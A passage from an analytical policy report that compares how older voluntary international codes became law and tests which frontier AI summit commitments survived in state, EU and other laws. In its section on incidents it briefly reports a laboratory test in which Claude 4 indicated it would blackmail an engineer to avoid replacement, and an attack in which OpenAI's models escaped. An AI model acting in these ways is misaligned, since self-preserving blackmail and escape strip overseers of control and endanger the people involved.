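There is much more doubt about whether banks are the reason. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, re-examined the statistical models behind the market explanation and challenged it. Banks can consult many other lists and buy profiles of individual customers, so they may learn little from the FATF's list. Other results are mixed. Nershi (2024) compared blacklisted countries with artificial counterparts built from similar countries and found that blacklisting reduced income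 per person in a third of the blacklisted countries. *Do Warnings Change Behavior*, published by the Inter-American Development Bank, estimates that being on the milder "grey" list reduces money flowing into a country by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP.

These findings may be compatible. A finance minister who believes that listing will scare off investors has a reason to change the law, whether or not the investors would have left, so the belief alone may be enough to predict legislation.

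Listing has also harmed some countries. Banks left some small and poor countries altogether, and for a time Vanuatu and Nauru had trouble finding any foreign bank that would deal with them. It is also less clear that the laws work than that countries passed them. Morse finds fewer and less deadly attacks in countries with comprehensive laws, but notes that a government worried enough to pass such a law is probably taking other precautions.

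### Hazardous chemicals

In the 1980s, companies could sell pesticides abroad that their own governments had banned at home, and officials in the importing country often didn't know about the ban. The proposed remedy was prior informed consent, in which an importing country receives information about a listed chemical and then decides whether to accept it, refuse it or accept it under conditions. Exporting countries are supposed to respect that decision.

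Governments left the prior informed consent procedure out of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's pesticide code in 1985, after exporters and manufacturers objected. Four years later, the organization and the UN Environment Programme added it to their voluntary texts and began to run it together. The European Community made it binding on its own exporters in 1992. That year, governments at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro called for a binding international version by 2000. Formal negotiations began in 1996, and governments adopted the Rotterdam Convention on September 10, 1998. A revised version of the voluntary procedure continued in the interim, and the convention took effect on February 24, 2004.

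David Victor's 1998 study of the voluntary system, which has "Learning by Doing" in its title, emphasizes the experience governments gained from it. Because the procedure was non-binding, governments could start it before they had agreed on every detail and correct it as they went. By the time they negotiated the treaty, officials had been sending and answering the notices for years. The treaty was not the result of a disaster like Chernobyl. The 1984 leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, drew attention to the industry, but it was a factory accident and had little to do with exports.

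The history fits that explanation, but it also fits a less flattering one, that manufacturers could accept the procedure more easily than a ban on exporting products their home country prohibits. The procedure lets trade continue wherever the importer agrees, and it leaves most of the burden of deciding to the importing country.

The earlier voluntary procedure did not prevent weaknesses in the treaty. Adding a chemical to the treaty's list requires consensus among the parties, and a few countries have repeatedly used this rule to keep out chrysotile asbestos, which causes cancer. The United States signed the convention in 1998 but has never ratified it.

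### Infant formula

In the 1970s, campaigners accused Nestlé and other companies of persuading poor mothers to give up breastfeeding for formula, which many of them had to mix with dirty water. American activists began boycotting Nestlé in 1977. On May 21, 1981, the World Health Assembly, where WHO member states meet, adopted a code on marketing breast milk substitutes. Under the code, companies should not advertise formula to the public, give mothers free samples or promote formula through hospitals.

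The Assembly chose a recommendation instead of trying to adopt a binding regulation, in the hope of wider support. The vote was 118 to 1, with only the United States against. In 1984 Nestlé promised to follow the code in developing countries, and the campaigners suspended their boycott. They resumed it four years later because they thought the company had broken its promise.

The code calls for each government to put it into national law. In a 2022 report with UNICEF and a network of campaign groups, the WHO scored the resulting national laws out of 100 for how closely they matched the code.

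| Legal measures in 2022 | Countries |
|---|---|
| Substantially aligned with the code (75 points or more) | 32 |
| Moderately aligned | 41 |
| Some provisions only | 71 |
| None | 50 |

After 41 years, 74% of the WHO's 194 members had put at least part of the code into law, but only 16% had laws that closely matched it. Counting every country with a law would therefore overstate the code's success. Under the labels this report uses for summit promises, most of these countries "narrowed" the code.

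A dispute in the Philippines showed how much depends on that national step. President Corazon Aquino put the code into law by executive order in 1986. When the health department later tightened its rules, partly on the basis of newer Assembly resolutions, the manufacturers sued. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that the 1981 code bound companies because Philippine law had adopted it, but that the later resolutions were only soft law. It struck down the department's complete ban on advertising.

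The evidence on causes is weaker here than for banking or terrorist financing because it comes mainly from histories of the campaign. These histories suggest that the code has lasted because legislators had a complete text to copy and campaign groups have monitored companies and lobbied governments ever since. But the companies have lobbied too, and no foreign regulator or bank punishes a country that leaves the code out of its law.

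### The United Nations code that failed

In 1972, President Salvador Allende of Chile told the UN General Assembly that the American company ITT had tried to bring down his government. The UN responded by creating a commission and a research center on transnational corporations, and governments began negotiating a code of conduct in 1977.

UN negotiators never finished the code of conduct for multinational companies. Developing countries wanted companies to respect local laws and stay out of politics. Rich countries wanted the code to protect companies as well, for example by requiring compensation under international law when a government seized their property. They also disagreed on whether the code should be binding. By the early 1980s, negotiators had settled much of the text but not these points. In 1992 they concluded that no consensus was possible, and the UN stopped running its research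 center as a separate body.

In a 2015 history, Karl Sauvant, who worked at the center, attributed the failure partly to a change in what developing countries wanted. After the debt crisis of the 1980s, many were competing for foreign investment and no longer wanted to frighten companies away. Soft law did survive in a smaller group, the OECD countries, which had adopted their own voluntary guidelines for multinational companies in 1976 and still use them.

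Shaffer and Pollack's theory of rivalry fits the outcome well. As governments gave up on the UN code of companies' duties, they signed binding treaties with each other that gave foreign investors enforceable rights. The UN counted 385 such treaties at the end of 1989 and 1,857 ten years later.

### The danger of choosing successes

Five of these six efforts produced at least some binding law, a far higher share than usual. The UN General Assembly passes hundreds of resolutions a year, and very few become treaties. Governments at the Rio meeting called for a binding chemicals procedure and also adopted non-binding principles on forests, but no global forest treaty has followed.

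A scandal and a permanent institution do not always lead to law. The failed UN code had both, as well as 15 years of negotiation. Looking only at successes would hide this. Ho and Morse partly avoid this problem by comparing countries that acted with countries that did not, but each studied a rule that had already spread widely. Their results are better evidence about which countries will adopt a successful rule than about which rules will succeed.

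With that caution, each case suggests something to look for.

| Case | Possible predictor of survival | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accidents | A finished text is available when a disaster harms people across borders | Only the cheapest duties became binding quickly |
| Bank capital | Firms risk losing foreign markets if their government ignores the rule | Many countries adopted weak versions |
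| Terrorist financing | A respected body publicly names those that fall short | Researchers dispute why it works, and the listed countries were mostly weaker ones |
| Hazardous chemicals | Officials and companies have already used the procedure and can live with it | The process took nine years and left out the United States |
| Infant formula | Legislators can copy a complete text, and campaigners keep watching | Most of the laws fall well short of the code |
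| Multinational companies | Powerful states agree on who should bear the costs | The debt crisis changed governments' interests at the same time |

### Where the comparison with AI is weak

Banks and formula companies operate in almost every country, so researchers can compare more than a hundred governments facing the same choice. But only a handful of companies build frontier models, and most of them are American or Chinese. Baker (2024) notes in *International law and advanced AI* that this concentration could make a binding agreement among a few states easier to reach, though other countries might not accept it as legitimate.

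Concentration also changes which governments have to be pressured. Governments fear the FATF's list because their banks need access to New York and London. With AI, mainly the US and Chinese governments would have to accept new limits, and no outside body has comparable leverage over either.

Of the differences between AI and these other fields, speed worries Wildeford most. He describes a common path in which companies adopt voluntary standards, learn which ones work, and then see the best become law. Aviation had decades to follow that path. Baker points out that governments took more than ten years to go from their first UN discussions of nuclear material to an agreed IAEA statute. A frontier model, by comparison, may be out of date within a year.

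But legislatures can act much faster than treaty negotiators. California enacted SB 53 16 months after the Seoul summit, less time than passed between the IAEA's guidelines and its notification treaty. Whatever part the summit played in that law, the slow history of treaties is a poor guide to how long a state statute takes, but a better one to how long governments might take to agree on shared risk thresholds.

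Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the IAEA, the Basel Committee or the WHO. Each of those bodies had members, regular meetings and staff who could keep working on a text between crises. The Council of Europe has a treaty on AI, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Neither the AI summits nor the network of safety institutes provides a permanent body that drafts rules. The IAEA's board could summon experts after Chernobyl who already had guidelines to work from, whereas governments facing a comparable AI disaster would first have to decide who should convene the experts.

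Baker expects that a serious incident could push governments toward binding rules, as one did in 1986. Wildeford objects that this only works if the disaster is survivable. After a dam in Austin, Pennsylvania, collapsed in 1911 and killed 78 people, the state passed its first dam safety law. A sufficiently bad AI accident might not leave legislators the chance to pass one.

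## What predicts whether a commitment survives

The older regimes suggest several things that might help a promise become law, such as a disaster or a persistent campaign. The frontier AI commitments now have enough of a record to test these ideas, though only roughly.

### The outcomes side by side

This table uses short labels for the survival outcomes and lists guidance and an institute's mandate separately, so there are six possible verdicts. A dash means the promise did not concern that government. The New York and Illinois duties are not yet in force.

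| Promise | Made by | California | New York | Illinois | EU | South Korea | US federal | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Companies | Kept | Kept | Kept | Guidance | Narrowed | Dropped | Dropped |
| Share information about incidents | Companies | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Narrowed | Dropped | Dropped |
| Assess models' risks | Companies | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Kept | Narrowed | Guidance | Institute |
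| Protect model weights | Companies | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Kept | Dropped | Guidance | Guidance |
| Explain the role of outsiders | Companies | Narrowed | Narrowed | Kept | Guidance | Dropped | Guidance | Dropped |
| Set limits on risk | Companies | Narrowed | Narrowed | Narrowed | Guidance | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
| Hold back models above the limit | Companies | Disclosure | Disclosure | Disclosure | Guidance | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |
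| Let governments test models | Companies | – | – | – | Narrowed | Institute | Institute | Institute |
| See that outsiders test models | Governments | – | – | – | Institute | Institute | Institute | Institute |
| Share test results with other countries | Governments | – | – | – | Institute | Institute | Institute | Institute |
| Propose shared risk thresholds | Governments | – | – | – | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped | Dropped |

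Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. In AGORA's copy of the Seoul text, the companies promised to invest in protecting unreleased weights from hackers and insiders. The three states require a large developer to describe and follow its security practices but set no minimum standard, so the promise counts as narrowed there. It counts as kept in the EU because, as CSIS notes, cybersecurity is one of the four duties the AI Act adds for the most capable models. South Korea's act has no specific duty of this kind, and Britain and the US federal government cover the subject only in guidance.

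Of the 53 verdicts on companies' promises, ten are "kept", seven of them in the American states. None of the 12 verdicts on governments' promises is "kept". Companies' promises to write or report something did much better than their promise to hold back a product.

### Did the summits cause the laws?

The argument that these laws descend from the Seoul commitments is that legislatures later required some of what companies had promised there, and at least one legislator has said this was intentional. IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, said the bill largely sought to replicate what companies had promised the Biden administration and the Seoul summit. He said the companies had not lived up to those promises and that New York was "holding them to even less than what they promised". TechRepublic's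 *RAISE Act* quotes him telling CNBC that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law".

In the rival account, from CSIS, the pledges and the laws evolved together, with the same companies and experts shaping both. CSIS adds that some of the advocacy groups involved shared philanthropic funders and that state legislators coordinated their bills. It doubts that Europe exported its rules to America and gives more credit to President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

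Dates can help decide between these accounts. If the laws derive from the Seoul summit, they should contain ideas that first appeared there.

| Date | Event | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | Rules for high-risk uses, none for frontier models |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make pledges to the White House | Red-teaming, protection of weights, information sharing |
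| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | Capability thresholds and a promise to pause |
| October 30, 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | The 10²⁶ compute threshold and a federal reporting duty |
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | Governments' role in testing |
| December 2023 | EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Duties for models with systemic risk |
| February 2024 | Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California | Mandatory safety protocols |
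| May 2024 | Seoul summit | Thresholds and stopping as promises by many companies |
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes SB 1047 | An expert group to advise on a replacement |
| June 2025 | The group reports; New York's legislature passes the first RAISE Act | A case for transparency; a ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk |
| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Detailed steps for meeting the AI Act |
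| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | The first enforceable state framework duty |

The Seoul summit cannot have caused the AI Act's main duties for frontier models, because negotiators had settled them five months earlier. The Code came afterward, and its rule that a company may proceed only if risk is acceptable is closer to the Seoul text than anything in American law is. But Anthropic's policy had contained much the same idea since 2023, and the summit spread it to more companies. When METR compared company policies in August 2024, every one it studied used capability thresholds.

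California's law has a well-documented origin independent of the Seoul summit. Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months before the summit and wrote SB 53 after it was vetoed. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, lists SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the expert group's report as the new bill's inspirations. Wiener's office wrote in *What They Are Saying* that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored it, said much the same. However, the senator's office named four companies (Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic) but no summit, and those companies had made similar promises to the White House ten months before Seoul.

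New York is the best case for a law descended from the Seoul commitments, because Bores, the bill's sponsor, linked it to Seoul. But the provision most like those commitments probably came from California's SB 1047. Tech Brew's *New York could be on the verge of a milestone AI safety* (2025) described the first version as prohibiting the release of models with catastrophic risk, which sounds like Commitment IV. The bill's test, however, was an "unreasonable" risk of "critical harm", both SB 1047's terms, whereas the companies in Seoul had written of "intolerable" risk. Governor Hochul's amendments then replaced most of the bill's text with California's.

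The chronology therefore supports CSIS's account, with two corrections. CSIS calls Executive Order 14110 the first internationally influential document on frontier AI governance, but the White House pledges came three months earlier. CSIS also says the order's compute threshold became a benchmark for EU negotiators, who may have borrowed the idea but set their own threshold at a tenth of the order's.

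Coevolution is also hard to disprove, because it predicts similar laws whichever forum acted first. It doesn't rule out some descent either, since people who moved between forums could have taken the Seoul text with them.

Influence is easier to document where legislators used what companies had accepted in one place to argue for a bill in another. A company that has publicly promised to do something finds it awkward to tell a legislature that it is impossible. In August 2025, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and Asm. Bores* (2025) cited the decision of Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI to follow the EU's Code as proof that objections to the RAISE Act were absurd. A month later, on the day Newsom signed SB 53, the same two sponsors announced in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that California had shown safeguards to be "both necessary and possible". Bores used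 the Seoul Commitments in the same way.

The summits probably made the American laws easier to pass, but they were not necessary for the AI Act and very likely not for SB 53. South Korea is the hardest case to judge. Its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act seven months after the government co-hosted the Seoul summit. The summit may have affected the timing, but legislators had been debating AI bills for years.

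### Six explanations

Legislators kept some summit promises and weakened others, which would need explaining even if the summits had caused every law. Six explanations are worth testing.

| Explanation | Premises | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Companies already did it | Companies fight new costs, and a rule that matches their current practice adds few | Promises that most developers were already keeping become full duties |
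| The wording was precise | Legislators copy usable text, and courts can enforce only clear duties | Precise promises survive better than vague ones |
| The duty fell on companies | A legislature can fine a company, but nobody can easily fine a government | Companies' promises become law and governments' do not |
| An incident created pressure | Visible harm makes inaction costly for politicians | Laws follow incidents and address what went wrong |
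| A sponsor and a regulator existed | Somebody has to write and defend a bill, and an existing agency can take on the work | Laws appear where both were already in place |
| Experts carried text between forums | Few people understand the subject, and they advise several governments | Measures these experts favor survive in many places |

### Companies already did it

California's legislators came close to giving this explanation in SB 53. The bill's findings, as reproduced in AGORA, state that the major developers had already made safety frameworks "an industry best practice". CSIS sees the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that resemble industry practice became law.

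The amendments to SB 53 are better evidence than the finished law, because they show what legislators gave up under pressure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the amendments narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns". They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some kinds of reportable incident to events that cause actual harm, but kept the duty to publish and follow a framework.

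The committee also names the opponents, all business groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wanted amendments. Anthropic supported it. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

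Testing the explanation properly requires knowing what companies were doing before the law. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement. It covers the 16 companies that made the White House pledges (seven in July 2023, eight that September, and Apple in July 2024). The study divided the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its weights to staff who need it. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two of the researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, then settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

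The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. The scores can't show whether the pledges changed the companies' behavior, since nobody took a similar measurement before July 2023. But the evidence ends nine months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it describes the companies' public practice before the state laws.

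| White House pledge | Average score | What the frontier laws did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking AI-generated content | 92% | Nothing in the state frontier laws; labeling rules elsewhere in the EU and Korean acts |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | Required by the three states with each new model |
| Research on societal risks | 55% | No duty |
| Information sharing | 53% | Incident reporting in the EU and the three states |
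| Red-teaming | 35% | Required by the EU; left to the company's own framework in the states |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No duty |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | No duty in the state laws |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Required by the EU; states require companies to describe and follow their practices |

The table shows no pattern of the highest-scoring pledges becoming the strongest duties, which suggests that legislators did not simply write existing practice into law. Watermarking's score is misleadingly high because companies that make no images or audio received full marks, but the eight that do still averaged 84%. The mismatch is more serious for information sharing. Only two of the 16 companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, showed that they shared non-public information with a government, yet incident reporting became one of the firmest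 duties in the new laws.

### The puzzle of model-weight security

Weight security had the lowest average score of any pledge. Wang and colleagues report the average as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results because they score Palantir inconsistently. Their text lists Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero, while their detailed table gives it 100%. Counting Palantir as zero produces 17%, but weight security ranks last with either figure.

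Yet nearly every frontier law covers weight security. CSIS found security measures in eight of the nine frameworks it compared. The exception was Anthropic's proposal for legislation. Anthropic nonetheless shared the top score among the companies Wang and colleagues discuss in their text, so a company can evidently have a practice without asking legislators to require it.

The zeros most companies received don't refute this explanation, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that a company was protecting its weights. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to explain publicly how, and a detailed explanation would help an attacker. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that at least one company met each indicator, so the others could have disclosed more without obvious harm. That is a fair criticism of the companies' openness, but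 it doesn't show how well they protected their weights.

Many of the zeros also belong to companies that the frontier laws were never likely to cover. According to the study, some signatories mostly do not develop models. If Palantir's score is counted as zero, every point for weight security went to a member of the Frontier Model Forum. The six members averaged 44%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two-thirds of the available points, Google and Amazon each earned a third, and Meta earned none. The large developers that SB 53 targets were therefore doing much more, at least on paper, than the overall average suggests.

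Companies also had good commercial reasons to protect their models from theft, because a stolen model is a lost investment as well as a possible danger to others. National security officials want to keep those models away from foreign governments. SB 53 adds little cost, because each company describes its own practices and may redact whatever would help an attacker.

The low score neither refutes nor supports the explanation, because a measure based on public documents can't distinguish a company that guards its weights quietly from one that hardly guards them.

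The Illinois audit requirement is a much better counterexample. Few developers, if any, were paying outsiders to audit their compliance with their own frameworks when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Almost three months later, six companies promised to hire auditors. Wildeford describes voluntary practice leading to law, but here the law came first.

The burden a duty places on large developers explains its survival better than whether they already performed it. Incident reports are short and confidential, most large developers already had a written framework, and a yearly audit doesn't delay releases. A rule against releasing a dangerous model, however, could keep a company from selling its main product. This explanation fits the American outcomes better than the others, but it is also easier to adjust after the fact because nobody has measured the burdens.

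### Precise wording

The promise to publish a framework specified a document, an author and a deadline, and it survived in all three states. The vaguest White House pledges, such as "protecting children" and "advancing privacy", did not become duties in the frontier laws. Wang and colleagues complain that nobody could say what counted as fulfilling them. They recommend that future commitments specify both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

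In Seoul, the companies promised to "work toward information sharing" on incidents. That wording was very vague, yet four jurisdictions now have incident reporting duties with fines. Commitment IV has a much clearer trigger and consequence, but no statute contains it. Legislators could take deadlines and definitions for incident reports from older data breach laws, so they didn't need precise wording from the companies.

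A vague promise is easier for a law to match. Precision may make a promise less likely to survive, because a company's lawyers can see exactly how it would burden the company.

Precise wording therefore does not predict whether a commitment survives. It does matter for enforcement, as the contrast between the firm and hedged passages of OpenAI's framework shows.

### Companies' duties and governments' duties

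Every promise in the "kept" category came from companies. Companies and ministers both made promises about risk thresholds at the same summit, a day apart. The companies promised to set their own limits, and a weaker version of that promise is now law in three states. The ministers' plan for shared thresholds produced nothing.

Companies had a deadline, and outsiders could grade each of them by name. Twenty-seven countries and the EU were jointly responsible for the ministers' plan, so none of them in particular had failed when it came to nothing. The summits also had no permanent staff to continue the work.

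Governments can bind themselves if they want to. South Korea wrote its safety institute into the AI Basic Act, and the EU gave its AI Office a statutory power to evaluate models. In both cases, a domestic legislature gave a public body a task without taking on any obligation to other countries.

Part of the contrast between governments' and companies' promises comes from the definition of "kept", which requires that an outsider can penalize a breach. Hardly anyone can fine a government for neglecting a summit promise, so governments' promises were always likely to miss that category. The thresholds' failure does not depend on this definition, since no official text adopted them. Whether a government or a company made a promise is a good guide to whether it will fail, but it can't explain why the companies' promise to publish survived when their promise to stop did not.

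### Incidents

The effects of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face fit this explanation. Members of the House introduced two bills to stop dangerous models within days of learning who was responsible. OpenAI asked California to extend a law it had opposed, and the White House accord in September covered models that break into computer systems.

None of this has produced a new statute, and the attack could not have caused the existing ones. Pritzker signed the last of the five laws on July 6, about three days before OpenAI's models began their escape. Legislators had adopted all five without an AI disaster. It is unfair to compare Congress's response in the almost five months since the attack with the Chernobyl treaties, which took five months, because Chernobyl was a far worse event.

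California's legislators acted on demonstrations of AI risk. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection told them about a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without special training used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. It also described a laboratory test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 indicated it would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

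Supporters also cited past failures in other industries. The California expert group pointed to tobacco companies that hid what they knew about cancer. Adam Billen of Encode AI told IAPP that the RAISE Act would avoid repeating the failure to legislate on social media. These laws could evidently pass without an incident, though an incident may still determine whether Congress passes anything stronger.

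### Sponsors and regulators

Wiener's persistence contributed a great deal to SB 53. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Wiener returned the next year with a narrower bill, and an early version passed the Senate 37 to 0. In New York, Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes kept defending the RAISE Act for the six months between its passage and the governor's signature.

Having a sponsor is weak evidence that a commitment will survive, because every law has one and so do some failed efforts. Wiener also sponsored SB 1047, which failed, so persistence alone doesn't explain why his second bill succeeded. In September 2026, a single objection blocked Senator Mark Warner's bill to write federal model testing into law. In Britain, the sponsor was the governing party, which had promised binding rules in its manifesto and had a large majority, but it still hasn't introduced a bill.

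Having a regulator ready seems to matter even less. California sends incident reports to its emergency services office, which had no particular experience with frontier models. New York had to create an office. The EU set up its AI Office in early 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the Act. Britain had a well-funded, technically expert institute before any of them, but has no frontier law. If anything, having a capable institute with voluntary access to models gave British ministers a reason to think they didn't need a law.

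A committed sponsor and an executive willing to sign both seem nearly necessary for a law to pass. Newsom and Hochul each decisively influenced the final text. These two conditions help explain where a law appears, but explain little about which commitments it will contain.

### Experts who moved between forums

Rishi Bommasani, who worked on both *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025) and the EU's Code, also co-wrote the study that scored companies on their White House pledges. According to the study, that research is unrelated to his work on the Code. Daniel E. Ho, who published a 2002 study of why countries adopted the Basel accord, was a senior adviser on the California report.

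Newsom could also more easily accept, politically, some of the ideas he had rejected from a legislator when they came from experts he had chosen. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, the experts' recommendations mostly mirrored the policies he had just vetoed, except on legal liability, which they hardly discussed. One of the California report's three leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

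But their recommendations did not always survive. The report recommended outside evaluation, and California's legislators removed the requirement. It also recommended whistleblower protections, which California and Illinois adopted and New York dropped. Yoshua Bengio argued on both sides of the Atlantic for strong outside scrutiny, and a voluntary European code included a qualified version of it.

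Experts are probably part of the reason the laws use similar concepts. A simpler explanation for the wording of the American statutes is that legislators copied each other. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect," meaning that once California had settled on a version the industry could tolerate, the bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moved toward it. Illinois is a partial exception because it copied the definitions but kept the audit.

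### How much the evidence can bear

In the United States, whether a law passes seems to depend mainly on having a determined sponsor and a willing governor, and which commitments it keeps at full strength on what they would cost large developers. This explanation fits Europe less well, because the EU required model evaluation despite doubts among several member states and kept outside evaluation in its Code despite industry objections.

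The table contains only eight promises by companies and three by governments, which is very little data for choosing among six explanations. The explanations also overlap. Publishing a framework was already common practice, was precisely worded, applied to companies and had expert support, so its survival fits four of the explanations and doesn't help distinguish between them. The promise to stop is more informative because it was fairly precise and applied to companies, but keeping it could be very expensive.

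The laws are also not independent. New York and Illinois copied much of California's text, so three matching verdicts in one row are closer to one observation than to three. Counting only California among the three states would reduce the "kept" verdicts on companies' promises from ten out of 53 to five out of 39. A statistical test that treated every cell as independent would greatly overstate the strength of the evidence.

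The labels also depend on judgment. A reasonable person could classify California's rule on weights as "turned into disclosure" instead of "narrowed", or say that the promises on incidents were always too vague to keep. Wang and colleagues had an easier task, with yes-or-no questions, and their two scorers still disagreed on almost a quarter of the 480 answers. They call the 76% agreement substantial, but two people answering by coin flip would agree on about half the answers, so it is less impressive than it looks. Choosing among six labels leaves even more room for disagreement.

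Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, faced the same difficulties when he rated six AI governance arrangements on six criteria by himself. He concluded that six cases can reveal patterns but not establish causes, and asked for independent raters to repeat the exercise. In his sample, the most capable AI systems also had the weakest institutions overseeing them, so he could not tell which caused the problems he found. The frontier laws present a similar problem, because the least burdensome promises were often also the most familiar.

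New bills will provide a better test because we can make predictions before we know the outcomes. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which requires outside review, is a good test case. If costs and the California template determine which commitments survive, legislators will remove that requirement before the bill becomes law. If they keep it, the Illinois audit will look less like an exception.
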